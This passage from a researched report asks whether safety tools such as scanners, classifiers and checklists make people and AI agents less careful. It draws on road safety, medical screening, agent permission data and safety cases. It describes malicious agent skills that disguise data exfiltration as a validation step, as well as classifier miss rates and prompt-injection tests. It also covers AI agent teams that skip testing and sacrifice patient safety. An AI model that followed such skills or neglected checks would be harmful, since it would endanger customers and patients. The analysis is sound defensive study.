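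Casualty figures don't show how people drove. In Newfoundland, researchers watched drivers before and after police began to enforce a seat belt law, and compared them with drivers in Nova Scotia, which had no such law. Belt use in Newfoundland rose from 16% to 77%. Drivers there did not follow more closely, run more amber lights or turn more riskily across oncoming traffic than those in Nova Scotia, and they drove more slowly on expressways. The study found no risk compensation in the behaviours where it should have appeared, but it provides no evidence about rarer ones, such as drunk driving.

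Experiments with individuals found somewhat more compensation. In one, people who first drove a go-kart round a track without a belt drove faster once they put one on. In a Dutch study on a 105-kilometre motorway route, people who did not normally wear belts drove faster when they had to wear one, and a follow-up found that new wearers were still driving faster and following other cars more closely. Both results come from people who had just gained a protection. By analogy, researchers looking for compensation in response to a scanner should probably study teams that recently adopted one and remember working without it.

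The belt studies are hard to reconcile with a complete offset, but they are consistent with a partial one. Any offset seems to harm mainly people the belts did not protect, such as pedestrians. Similarly, if a team exposes more customer records because it has a scanner, the customers bear the added risk.

### Bicycle helmets

Most studies do not support the argument, long made by opponents of compulsory bicycle helmets, that helmets make cyclists reckless. *Bicycle helmets and risky behaviour* (Esmaeilikia, Radun and colleagues, 2018) searched for every study with data on the question and found 23. Eighteen did not support the argument, three had mixed results and two supported it.

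Neither of the two supportive studies showed that cyclists ride more dangerously in a helmet. One found that motorists left the researcher less room when overtaking his bicycle if he wore a helmet. The other, *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking* (Gamble and Walker, 2016), tested people in a laboratory with an eye-tracking device attached to either a helmet or a baseball cap. Those in the helmet took more risks in a computer game about inflating a balloon. The helmet could not protect them from anything in the game, so they were not compensating for extra protection. Gamble and Walker suggest that it unconsciously brought safety to mind and so made people bolder in general. If scanners have a similar effect, a "safe" label might encourage risks unrelated to what the tool checked. One laboratory experiment is weak evidence for that idea, and a label might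 not affect people the way the helmet did.

The 18 unsupportive studies are weaker evidence than one might expect from their number, because most compared people who wear helmets with people who don't. Among 22,814 Spanish cyclists injured in crashes, for instance, those who had committed a traffic violation were less likely to have worn a helmet. Cautious people may both wear helmets and obey the rules, which would hide any effect of the helmet on a particular person's behavior. Comparisons between companies with and without scanners have the same problem.

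Only three of the 23 studies measured how the same cyclists rode with and without a helmet. In one, 35 people in Oslo rode 400 metres downhill. Regular helmet wearers rode more slowly without their helmets, while the others rode at the same speed either way. The Norwegian researchers saw this as support for risk compensation. Esmaeilikia and colleagues disagreed, because slowing down after losing protection does not prove that people speed up after gaining it.

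Their objection is fair but not conclusive. Regular wearers may have become faster riders years earlier because of their helmets, or they may have ridden more slowly without one because it felt strange. People who did not usually wear helmets are more informative, because the helmet was a new protection for them, and it did not make them faster. A later randomised study gave such riders time to get used to the helmet and again found no difference in speed. But speed is only one kind of risk, and a short ride may not show what happens over months.

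Any compensation is probably small compared with the protection. *Effectiveness of bicycle helmets and injury prevention*, a review of earlier meta-analyses, concluded that helmets' reduction in deaths and serious injuries likely outweighs any effect of changed behaviour.

### What people do after a negative medical test

Brakes, belts and helmets protect people directly, whereas a negative screening result, like a clean scan, provides only information. The interviews and surveys described earlier had no comparison group, so they could not show how much such results change behaviour.

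Cooper, Harvie and French (2017), in *Do negative screening test results cause false reassurance?*, looked for trials that compared people who had received a negative result with people who had not been screened. They found nine studies with 55 measures of perceived risk, worry, self-rated health, and habits such as smoking, diet, exercise and drinking. The measures were taken between immediately and 11 years after screening. Differences between the groups were typically small, and few were statistically significant. With 55 measures and the usual 5% threshold, about three would be significant by chance even if negative results had no effect. Cooper and colleagues concluded that false reassurance should not count as a significant harm of screening.

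This is the most relevant null result for clean scans, and it should lower confidence that reassurance does much harm. But it is not strong evidence of no effect. Cooper and colleagues found a high risk of bias, and many of the studies did not measure behaviour validly, which tends to obscure real differences.

The review also did not cover the behaviour that worried the bowel cancer patients, who had taken later symptoms less seriously. Whether people see a doctor about bleeding after a negative test is a separate question from whether they exercise or drink. A negative bowel test also gives people little motive to take up smoking, so Hedlund's third condition is only weakly met. A team with a clean scan has a stronger motive to skip reading the skill, because reading it is tedious and serves the same purpose as the scan.

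Norwegian bowel screening trials show how to make a fair comparison and why good measurements are scarce. In one trial, researchers invited 21,000 people, drawn at random from the population register, to a single examination of the lower bowel. One project within the trial studied whether screening has undesirable effects on lifestyle. *Lifestyle as a predictor for colonic neoplasia in asymptomatic individuals* explains that the organisers feared a long questionnaire would discourage people from attending, so the researchers had to fit their lifestyle questions on a single page. A company studying its own reviewers might face the same problem if detailed logging annoyed them or changed how they behaved.

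A later Norwegian pilot invited 140,000 people, offering half of them one bowel examination and the other half a stool test every two years, for up to four rounds (*Lifestyle predictors for inconsistent participation to fecal based colorectal cancer screening*). Someone reassured by one stool test can skip the next and so lose part of the programme's intended protection.

Feeling protected seems to lead some people to skip later scans in lung cancer screening, which works only if people return every year. Anghel, Folea and colleagues (2026), in *Patient and Healthcare Provider Barriers in the LDCT Lung Cancer Screening Continuum*, cite a study in which 23.7% of patients with a negative first scan came back after one year and only 2.8% after two. They also attended less consistently than patients with an unclear result. Anghel and colleagues suggest that patients with a negative scan may feel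 falsely secure or not understand that the scan has to be repeated.

The comparison with unclear results cannot show whether reassurance keeps people away or alarm brings them back, because an unclear result gives people a new reason to return. Cost, inconvenience and fear of cancer also keep people away. Still, the decline is so steep that nobody should assume people will repeat a check that found nothing. The equivalent for agent skills would be a team that scans a skill once and never scans its updates.

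Lung screening also shows that a check can lead to safer behaviour. Anghel and colleagues describe screening as an established "teachable moment" for giving up smoking, and report that it saves the most lives when clinics combine it with help to quit. Similarly, when a scanner reports no findings, it could prompt the user to confirm that the skill will run in isolation.

Even a good study of everyone with a negative result could miss the most serious harm, which falls on people whose disease the test missed. If they make up 1% of the group, the average mostly reflects the other 99%, for whom slightly less vigilance does little damage. Petticrew, Sowden and colleagues (2000), in *False-negative results in screening programmes*, searched 6,660 abstracts for evidence on the consequences of missed cases. They found eight studies on the psychological effects of negative results in general, and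 only one with direct evidence on false negatives.

### How much care a team can lose before the tool stops helping

None of this evidence gives an offset that can be applied to AI tools, but one can calculate how much less careful a person would have to become to cancel a tool's benefit. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026) offers a starting point, using laboratory hazards as an example. A person who finds 80% of hazards works with an AI tool that finds 70%. If their errors are independent, both miss 20% × 30% = 6% of hazards. If the person is tired and finds only 50%, both miss 15%, which is still less than the 20% that a rested person would miss alone.

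Let h be the share of hazards that the reviewer misses when working alone, t the share that the tool misses, and r the share of the tool's misses that the reviewer also misses when using the tool. If the team fixes everything the tool flags, then:

share of hazards missed with the tool = t × r

The tool stops helping when the team misses as many hazards as the reviewer would alone, which happens when t × r = h, or r = h/t. With Radpour's numbers, r is then 20%/30%, or 67%, so the reviewer must find more than a third of the hazards the tool missed for the tool to help. If errors are independent, an attentive reviewer finds 80% of those hazards, and that rate would have to drop to 33% before the benefit disappeared.

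A drop that large would be dramatic, but the tool's errors and the reviewer's are often not independent. A cleverly disguised instruction, for example, is hard for both a scanner and a person to spot. In the mammography study, readers working without the software also did much worse on the cancers it had left unmarked. The table shows how such dependence changes the result for 100 hazards. In each row, the reviewer working alone finds 80 and the tool finds 70.

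| Share of the tool's 30 misses that an attentive reviewer finds | Hazards missed with the tool | Hazards the tool saves the team from missing | Fall in detection that cancels the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (independent errors) | 6 | 14 | from 80% to 33% |
| 50% | 15 | 5 | from 50% to 33% |
| 33% (the tool finds nothing new) | 20 | 0 | none needed |

In the last row, the tool misses all 20 hazards that the reviewer misses, plus ten more. Its 70% detection rate looks useful, but the tool adds nothing to the reviewer's work, so any loss of attention makes the team less safe. In the middle row, the tool's benefit disappears if the reviewer loses just a third of their ability to find the hazards it misses. A company could estimate which row applies by having attentive people review a set of skills without the tool and counting how many of the tool's misses they find.

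Attackers who adapt to the scanner also reduce the margin. If the scanner misses 90% of their skills, r can be at most 20%/90%, or 22%. Even with independent errors, detection can then fall only from 80% to 78% before the benefit is gone. A tool that rarely misses anything leaves a larger margin, as in the earlier example with 100 bugs.

The assumption that the team fixes everything the tool flags is also generous. Suppose the team wrongly dismisses one in ten correct warnings, perhaps because it has seen so many false alarms. Seven of the 100 hazards then get through even though the tool found them. The reviewer can miss only 13 of the 30 hazards that the tool missed, so the reviewer's detection rate can fall no lower than 57%, instead of 33%.

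### Greater exposure and fewer safeguards

So far the calculation holds the number of skills constant. If the team installs more of them, the expected harm grows in proportion. It also grows if each successful attack can reach more data. With E as the new level of exposure relative to the old one, the tool's benefit is gone when:

E × t × r = h

If the reviewer is attentive and makes errors independently of the tool, the team misses 6% of malicious skills instead of 20%. It could then install 3.3 times as many skills before total harm returned to its old level. In the example where the reviewer finds only half of what the tool misses, it could install 1.3 times as many.

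Two moderate changes in behavior can together outweigh a scanner's benefit, even if neither would alone. Suppose the scanner catches 70% of malicious skills, its errors are independent of the reviewer's, and the reviewer's detection rate falls from 80% to 60%. The team now misses 12% of malicious skills, compared with 20% before it had the scanner. If the reviewer stayed as careful as before but the team installed twice as many skills, the expected harm would be the same as from missing 12% at the old volume. If both changes happen, the equivalent figure is 24%, and the team is worse off than it was without the scanner. Someone who measured only reading time, or only the number of skills installed, would conclude that the scanner had helped.

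More exposure may still be worthwhile. A team that installs twice as many skills presumably gets more work done, just as Peltzman's driver arrives sooner. The equation shows when total harm returns to its original level, but it doesn't show whether the extra work justifies that harm or whether the people who bear it would agree.

Dropping a different kind of safeguard, such as isolation, can do more damage than careless reading. Suppose isolation stops 90% of the malicious skills that get past review. The table shows what happens to 100 malicious skills, again assuming that errors are independent.

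| Safeguards in use | Skills that get past scan and review | Skills that do harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attentive reviewer and isolation, no scanner | 20 | 2 |
| Scanner, attentive reviewer and isolation | 6 | 0.6 |
| Scanner and isolation, no reviewer | 30 | 3 |
| Scanner and attentive reviewer, no isolation | 6 | 6 |

A team that adds the scanner and drops isolation suffers three times as much harm as before, even though its reviewer is just as careful. If it drops the reviewer instead, it is also worse off than before it had the scanner, but by much less. With an attentive reviewer, isolation would still have to stop more than two-thirds of what reaches it for the team to keep any of the scanner's benefit.

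These figures depend on isolation failing for different reasons than the scanner and the reviewer do. An attacker could write a skill that sends the customer table through an email service the company already allows. The scanner and the reviewer might both mistake the instruction for ordinary business, and isolation that blocks only unknown addresses would let the message through. Because all three safeguards could fail together against such a skill, the team would need a fourth safeguard, such as a limit on how many records the agent can read at once.

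## Software developers and users of AI agents

The closest research on whether a team drops isolation after a clean scan comes from computer security. Antivirus software, much like a skill scanner, looks for threats, usually finds none, and leaves users to decide how careful to be. Companies that sell AI agents have also recently begun to publish figures on how people supervise these agents. The figures come from real work, but they rarely show what the same people would have done without the tool.

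### Antivirus software and riskier behaviour

Renaud and Warkentin (2017), in *Risk Homeostasis in Information Security*, suggested that researchers study several ways protection might make computer users careless. People might click on more links if their email provider filters out phishing, make fewer backups if their antivirus software has recently caught an attack, or install more apps if they believe the app store tests them. *Theorising on risk homeostasis in the context of information security behaviour* also called the topic under-explored.

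This is partly because the effect is hard to test. Experimenters are not allowed to expose people to real harm, and people behave differently when they have nothing to lose. Renaud and Warkentin cite a study by Egelman and Schechter in which participants ignored security warnings because the laptop belonged to the researcher. Comparing companies has the drawbacks described earlier. Employees also know which behaviour their employer considers "good", so they may change what they do for reasons unrelated to risk.

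Renaud and Warkentin applied Hedlund's four conditions for risk compensation to antivirus software and doubted that it meets the first condition, because it mostly works out of sight. They also described how some people were more willing to use their credit cards online because they knew the bank would refund fraudulent charges, and probably gained from taking the extra risk.

In *The Case against Commercial Antivirus Software*, Jardine (2020) tested a revised version of risk homeostasis theory, in which new security technology can sometimes do harm. Studies of people who already use antivirus software are subject to selection bias, as are studies of cyclists who already wear helmets, though the bias may run in the opposite direction. Someone who often visits dangerous websites has more reason to buy protection, so a high infection rate among buyers would not prove that the software made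 them careless.

A laboratory experiment avoided some of these problems. Participants monitored a computer system for intrusions, and each check had a cost. When security improved, they monitored the system less well, but this offset only part of the benefit. Recent incidents also affected how often they checked, even though incidents occurred at random.

Checking somewhat less often is sensible when security improves. Suppose intrusions happen every a days on average, a check costs c, and an undetected intrusion costs d per day. If intrusions are rare, the cheapest interval between checks is about √(2ac/d) days. With an intrusion every 200 days, $100 per check and $1,000 per day of undetected intrusion, that is 6.3 days. If a scanner then stops three-quarters of intrusions, the cheapest interval doubles to 12.6 days. Each intrusion lasts twice as long on average, but there are only a quarter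 as many, so the losses from them fall by half. The losses return to their old level only if the team waits about 25 days between checks.

### How closely users supervise an agent

Until August 2026, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked users by default to approve each command or file change. Users could also let it work without asking. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions did this in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with about 750.

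Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. A turn is the period from when the agent starts working to when it stops. Anthropic interprets the increase in interruptions as a shift from approving every step to intervening when something goes wrong. The Decoder, however, reported that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

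The change of method may well be sensible, because people have less reason to check each step if an agent makes fewer mistakes. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the number of times staff intervened fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

However, a higher interruption rate is weak evidence that people are watching for danger. When Anthropic had Claude sort the reasons for interruptions, it found that people most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%) or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). People also interrupted because they already had enough help, wanted to do the next step themselves, or had changed their minds about the task. Some of the corrections may have prevented harm, but none of the five most common categories was specifically about stopping a dangerous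 action.

Interruptions would also rise if users were no more watchful than before, because users who have turned approval off can no longer refuse a bad command and have to interrupt the agent instead. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. An interruption can also come too late, since stopping an agent after it has uploaded a customer table does not undo the upload.

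By August 2026, Anthropic had become more critical of manual approval. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that users approved 97% of permission requests but rejected 39% of the plans that the agent presented for approval. Careful review could produce the 97% rate if that share of the commands were harmless, but the rejected plans show that users were willing to say no when they had a larger decision to make.

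Many users had also weakened the permission prompts. By June 2026, almost half of the active users of the command-line version had written rules that let some shell commands run without asking, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow practically anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Users may do this just because they are tired of clicking, even if they don't feel protected.

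Anthropic studied 1,053 paid testers as they worked on a coding task in a test environment. At one point in each session, the text of a permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The decline suggests that people check less as requests pile up. The low starting point is harder to interpret, because the testers were not working on their own projects and, like the people with the researcher's laptop, had little to lose. The experiment measured fatigue from repeated requests, and none of the testers saw a clean result, so it cannot show how much less people check after one.

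### When a classifier approves actions instead of the user

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how a classifier, a model that sorts actions into "allow" and "block", decides what the agent may do in auto mode. The agent can read files and edit those inside the project without a check. For most other actions, such as running commands, a quick first pass flags anything doubtful, and a slower second pass rechecks what was flagged. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, the user has to step in.

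The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision, or the contents of files and web pages the agent has read. With the table-summarising skill, it would receive the user's request for a summary and the agent's attempt to send customer records to an outside address, without the sentence that calls the upload a validation step. This makes it a useful addition to a skill scanner, which examines the skill's text before the agent acts.

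Anthropic has published several miss rates for the classifier.

| Dangerous actions in the test | Share the classifier allowed |
|---|---|
| 52 real cases of an agent going beyond what the user wanted | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| Commands shown to the paid testers | 11% |
| Artificial attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, after improvements to the classifier | 7% |

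Anthropic calls the 17% miss rate "the honest number" because it comes from real work. With only 52 cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

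Whether auto mode makes someone safer depends on how carefully they reviewed commands before. The paid testers missed 86% of the dangerous commands, while the classifier missed 11%. If someone as inattentive as the testers switched to auto mode, the agent could attempt almost eight times as many dangerous commands before total harm returned to its old level. A careful user who had missed 5% would suffer more than twice as much harm, even if the agent attempted no more dangerous commands than before. Anthropic says auto mode is "arguably a regression" for people who carefully approve every action.

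A company could keep both checks, but an inattentive person adds very little. The classifier allowed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers rejected only six of those, or 5%, compared with 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked. The commands that got past the classifier were probably harder for people to recognise too, so the errors were not independent.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among these, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode involved serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for. This comparison is weaker than the experiment because users were not randomly assigned to a mode. Anthropic still recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to live production systems. If users follow that advice, manual sessions will include more of the work where a mistake does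 serious damage.

In one test of auto mode, the outside evaluator Trajectory Labs tried 72 attacks that hide instructions in material the agent reads, ten times each, and none succeeded against three Claude models. But without auto mode or other safeguards, such attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models only 0.09% of the time on average. At that rate, a tester would expect less than one success in 720 attempts. The result is good news about the models but very little evidence of how much the classifier adds.

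Teams and companies that adopted auto mode produced about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code). This increases exposure, but only slightly compared with the gain for an inattentive user. Anthropic's figures don't show whether people watch the agent less closely, or give it access to more sensitive systems, once the classifier is on.

### Scans built into app builders and skill marketplaces

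Some products run a security scan for people who have never looked for security problems. Lovable, a company whose software builds web apps from written descriptions, added one in April 2025. Many of the apps built with it keep their data in an online database that needs rules about which users may read which rows. Matt Palmer, an engineer at Replit, a competitor, pointed out that the scan checked whether such rules existed, but not whether they were correct. A rule that let every visitor read every customer's address could therefore pass.

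Palmer had earlier examined 1,645 Lovable apps and found 170 with missing or inadequate rules. This shows how common the problem was, but not how the scan affected people's behaviour, because the scan did not yet exist. A user with no programming experience, like a team that has never read a skill, may have no code review to give up. But after a clean scan, the user might put real customer data into an app that had held only test data.

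Marketplaces for agent skills show scan results next to the skill a user is about to install. OpenClaw, the agent project behind the ClawHub marketplace, announced in February 2026 that it would scan skills with the security service VirusTotal. It warned that scanning was not a complete solution, and that a skill with malicious instructions in ordinary language might not match any known threat. This warning, like Cisco's about its own scanner, is justified because scanners do miss some malicious skills.

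A user may never read the announcement but will probably see the badge, and could easily take ClawHub's "Pass" to mean that the skill is safe. No one yet knows whether badges lead people to install more skills or read fewer of them. Renaud and Warkentin asked essentially the same question about app shops in 2017. A marketplace could test the effect of a badge by showing it to only a random half of its visitors.

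### Developers who work with AI reviewers

Professional developers see an AI reviewer's mistakes more often than most users see a scanner's, because they work on the same code afterwards. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, published in November 2026, reports a survey at a large software company where 82% of respondents had used AI for review. Of those who answered the question, 54% said that AI comments failed to catch all the important issues at least half the time.

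Many developers evidently do not believe that code is fine just because AI has reviewed it. Even so, 46% said they worried at least half the time that their own review was insufficient after relying on AI. They may be right to worry, or they may be conscientious people whose reviews are good enough. The survey recorded opinions and did not measure how many problems anyone missed. Far more respondents said that AI had improved the quality of their reviews (78%) than said it had made it worse (4%).

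Developers reported reviewing code less thoroughly since AI began to write more of it. When asked how often their reviews were less thorough than they wanted, 47% said more often than before and 19% said less often. But 60% also said they more often received changes that were too large, and 42% felt more pressure to review quickly. Both can lead developers to skim code whether or not an AI has reviewed it first, so these answers don't show that trust in the AI reviewer was the cause.

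Checking can also increase as people get used to a new tool. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) examined pull requests written by AI agents in public software projects. In mid-2025, more than half of the accepted pull requests had received no human review. By early 2026, the share had fallen to about 14%, roughly the same as for code written by people.

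That fall is hard to reconcile with the idea that people steadily relax as they gain experience with AI. But Agarwal and colleagues cite a study by Yu and colleagues that followed individual reviewers and found that they approved more and commented less over time. Both could be true if projects made review more common while each reviewer became less thorough. Whether agents' code gets more independent review than human code also depends on what counts as independent. For 40.1% of the agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had set the agent to work. Agents' code gets more independent review than human code if those cases count, and less if they don't.

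In *Automated Code Review In Practice*, Cihan, Haratian and colleagues (2024) followed developers at the appliance maker Beko before and after the company introduced an AI reviewer. The average time to close a pull request rose from 5 hours 52 minutes to 8 hours 20 minutes, although the trend differed between projects. Developers were evidently not using the AI's review to rush changes through, but they may have spent the extra time responding to its comments rather than searching more carefully for problems it had missed.

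### Warnings of a false sense of security

Experts often warn that a safety tool will give people a "false sense of security". *OpenAI's new safety tools* (Nolan, 2025), published in *Fortune* in November 2025, reported such a warning about two free models that OpenAI had released. The models check whether the requests to an AI system and its answers follow a company's written rules. Some experts feared that attackers could study the published models and find ways around them, while companies believed they were well protected.

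Cisco's open-source scanner has the same weakness. The *Fortune* article contains no evidence that any company removed another safeguard. The experts disagreed about the overall effect. Vasilios Mavroudis of the Alan Turing Institute expected publication to strengthen defences in the long run, even if it caused some problems at first.

No published experiment appears to have randomly given some people a clean result from an AI safety tool and recorded which safeguards they kept. The laboratory study of silent defects came close, but all the programmers had the same automatic checks. Anthropic's experiment measured how people respond to permission requests. The claim that clean results make AI developers drop other safeguards is therefore still a prediction based on other fields.

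### AI agents that check less in a team

AI agents increasingly receive test results and reports from other agents, so it also matters how they check that information. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, each with a project manager and eight coders all running on the same Claude model. In one task, the agents had to write a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep costs to an average of $1,000 per patient. The data made it impossible to do both, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up.

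Teams of agents usually gave up more sepsis detection than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the detection rate was 59 percentage points lower for programs by teams than for programs by single agents, which means 16 or 17 more missed cases among the 28 sepsis patients in the test data. The gap was about 35 points for two other models, and one point and five points for the remaining two.

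Each coder was responsible for one part of the program. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on real data, less likely to discover that it missed patients, and less likely to try to fix the problem after finding it. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility. In a statistical analysis, these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap. They accounted for much less of the gap in a second task, building a program that recommends news articles without spreading misinformation.

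Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when they were told to look for safety problems in the whole system. The best remedy was to have the project manager write down the safety requirements first and to put one agent in charge of the finished program's safety, with permission to change any part of it. With both measures, teams detected about as many sepsis cases as single agents did.

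The study shows that each part of a job can have someone assigned to it while nobody checks the whole. An agent that installs skills could similarly treat "no findings" as a sign that security is another program's job. But the teams in the study were not responding to a clean result, and a language model's reasons for skipping a test may differ from a person's. Researchers could test this with the same method by giving half of the teams a scan report with no findings and counting how many still test the skill before using it. They could repeat the experiment dozens of times without exposing anyone to harm. The risk of harm was one of the main obstacles in the research on antivirus software.

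## Certificates, checklists and audits

The team that scanned the table-summarising skill knows roughly what the scanner did. A year later, a customer asks whether the company checks the software its agents use. Someone in another department finds the old report, sees "no findings" and ticks "yes" on a form. That person may not know that the scan ran without a language model or that the skill has had three updates since, and the customer sees only the tick.

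Filing the result as proof also gives people an incentive to get around findings when the company needs a clean result to install a skill or win a contract. Suppose 5% of skills are malicious, and a skill's publisher can choose any of five scanners, each of which detects 80% of malicious skills and wrongly flags 10% of good ones. If the scanners' errors are independent, 67% of malicious skills will get past at least one of them. Even if every scan is honest, the publisher can show the customer only a clean result. A certificate from a scanner of the publisher's choice then lowers the risk that a skill is malicious from 5% to only 3.4%, compared with 1.2% for a single scanner that the customer picked.

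### Safety work that cannot reveal a problem

Some safety work produces a clean result whatever the facts are. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, use the term "probative blindness" for safety work that gives people assurance the facts don't justify. They see it in both past accidents and everyday safety work. Engineers acting honestly can hold every meeting, complete every form and become more confident without doing anything that would have exposed a fault.

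One way to check for this is to ask what the work would have produced if the system had been dangerous. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), which sets out a method for building safety arguments, recommends asking whether an unreliable system could have passed the same tests as a reliable one. Bayes' rule depends on the same comparison. If a review approves 95% of safe systems and 90% of dangerous ones, and 5% of all systems are dangerous, approval lowers the probability that a system is dangerous only from 5% to 4.7%. Anyone who assumes that the review catches most dangerous systems will lower their estimate far too much.

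A long run of approvals can come from a review that misses serious faults or from a good review of safe systems. Planting serious faults in systems under review can help distinguish the two. If reviewers approve a system with such a fault, their earlier approvals were probably little evidence that those systems were safe.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a British military patrol aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave investigated the wider causes for *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Fuel had probably overflowed during mid-air refuelling and met a hot-air duct. The manufacturers had fitted the original duct in about 1969, extended the system in about 1979 and added permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989. Each of these steps introduced a design flaw that contributed to the fire.

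A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. British rules made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft in September 2002, so that engineers would identify and reduce catastrophic hazards before they caused an accident. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team drew up the Nimrod's safety case between 2001 and 2005, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. The work cost more than £400,000, according to a passage from Haddon-Cave's review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*. Haddon-Cave concluded that careful work would have revealed the fire risk and prevented the loss of Nimrod XV230.

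Many of the people involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That record was weaker evidence than it seemed, because the three design flaws had existed together only since about 1989. When work on the safety case began, the relevant record covered about 12 years. If every failure rate was equally plausible at the start, Littlewood and Strigini's formula for software gives a rough estimate of a 29% chance of failure within the next five years, even after 12 years without one. The engineers knew much more about the aircraft than this calculation includes, but its record alone could not give them a strong guarantee.

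Because of this assumption, the search for hazards became paperwork. BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", including H73, the fire hazard from the hot duct. According to Haddon-Cave, the company gave the impression at handover meetings in 2004 that the job was complete, and deliberately did not disclose how much remained. The ministry's team did not read the company's reports carefully, and later classed H73 as "Tolerable". QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of the reports. Each of the three organisations relied on work that another had not done properly, although their involvement made it seem that the safety case had been checked several times.

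H73 was in the safety case all along, so the failure resembles that of the skill detectors that identified malicious behaviour and still let the skill through. A manager who read only the conclusion would have known less about the danger than an engineer who read the list of open hazards.

Haddon-Cave wrote that the handover lulled the ministry's team and QinetiQ into a false sense of security. The inquiry is good evidence that the safety case reassured people who should have asked questions. It cannot show that they were less careful than they would have been without one, because the flaws had gone unnoticed for years before anyone wrote it, and the ministry was also under heavy pressure to cut costs. The clearest harms were the missed opportunity to find the flaws and the loss of money and effort that Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* points out could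 have gone into managing safety.

Haddon-Cave recommended shorter, more focused documents called "risk cases", a name that would draw attention to what could go wrong. The ministry accepted 80 of the review's 84 recommendations, as Haddon-Cave noted in a December 2009 statement, *Nimrod Review*. But *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that the ministry rejected risk cases after reviewing the idea. In a speech to the nuclear industry, Haddon-Cave (2017) again listed "prior assumptions of safety" and "audits of process only" among the failings of military safety cases.

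### What auditors notice and what they write down

Evidence on whether audits find serious problems is mixed. In the workplace safety magazine *Safeguard*, Peter Bateman summarised research by Ben Hutchinson which found that safety audits did not effectively detect the weak signals that precede disasters and served more as a source of comfort. By contrast, the hospital boards studied by Gelderen and colleagues (2017) considered internal audits effective and said they helped them identify problems and change hospital policy. These opinions are limited evidence, because a board reassured by an ineffective audit might also call it effective.

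The boards identified a weakness in the reports, which omitted signs of an unsafe culture or poor communication that auditors could pick up when they visited a department and interviewed staff. Someone who reads only the report may therefore get a more reassuring picture than the auditor had.

Readers also struggle to notice what a document leaves out. *The Next Accident Awaits*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, describes experiments with fault trees, diagrams of the possible causes of a failure. Experts who reviewed a tree with branches removed underestimated how much was missing. The same discussion cites a study by Greenwell and colleagues that found omitted evidence in all three safety cases it examined. An independent reviewer who receives only the company's document may miss its most important gap. Reviewers could reduce this risk by listing the ways the system might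 cause harm before they read the document.

Even a thorough assessment can be wrong, and *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) argues that risk estimates should include that possibility. Suppose an assessment puts the chance of a serious accident at one in a million per year. If there is a 1% chance that the assessment rests on a false assumption and the true figure is one in 1,000, the overall risk is about 11 in a million. More than nine-tenths of that risk comes from the chance that the assumption is false, and further tests that rely on the same assumption would barely reduce it.

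### Surgical checklists

A checklist can improve safety directly if it leads people to do things they would otherwise forget. Haynes and colleagues tested this in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (2009). Eight hospitals in eight countries introduced a 19-item list, which included confirming the patient's identity and counting instruments and sponges. The researchers compared 3,733 patients before the change with 3,955 after it.

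*Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) covered more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before and the three months after each hospital adopted a checklist.

| Study | Deaths before | Deaths after | Complications before | Complications after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haynes and colleagues | 1.5% | 0.8% | 11.0% | 7.0% |
| Urbach and colleagues | 0.71% | 0.65% | 3.86% | 3.82% |

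Neither change in Ontario was statistically significant. For deaths, the 95% confidence interval ran from a 20% reduction in the odds to a 3% increase. The Ontario data are therefore compatible with a worthwhile benefit, but not with the near-halving of deaths in the first study.

Differences between the hospitals may explain part of the difference in results. The first study included hospitals in poorer countries, where teams may have been missing more of the basic steps. In the richer countries, the fall in deaths was smaller and not statistically significant. Ontario's hospitals started with a lower death rate, which left less room for improvement.

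The hospitals also introduced the checklist differently. In the first study, local teams trained staff, and researchers collected data on what happened in the operating theatre. Even then, only 57% of patients received all six of the basic safety steps that the researchers tracked, up from 34% before. Ontario made hospitals report publicly how often they used a checklist, and they reported very high rates. In an editorial on the Ontario study, the surgeon Lucian Leape argued that many teams had probably not really used the checklist. If a nurse ticks every box while the surgeon is still washing, the hospital reports the same rate as if the whole team had stopped to talk.

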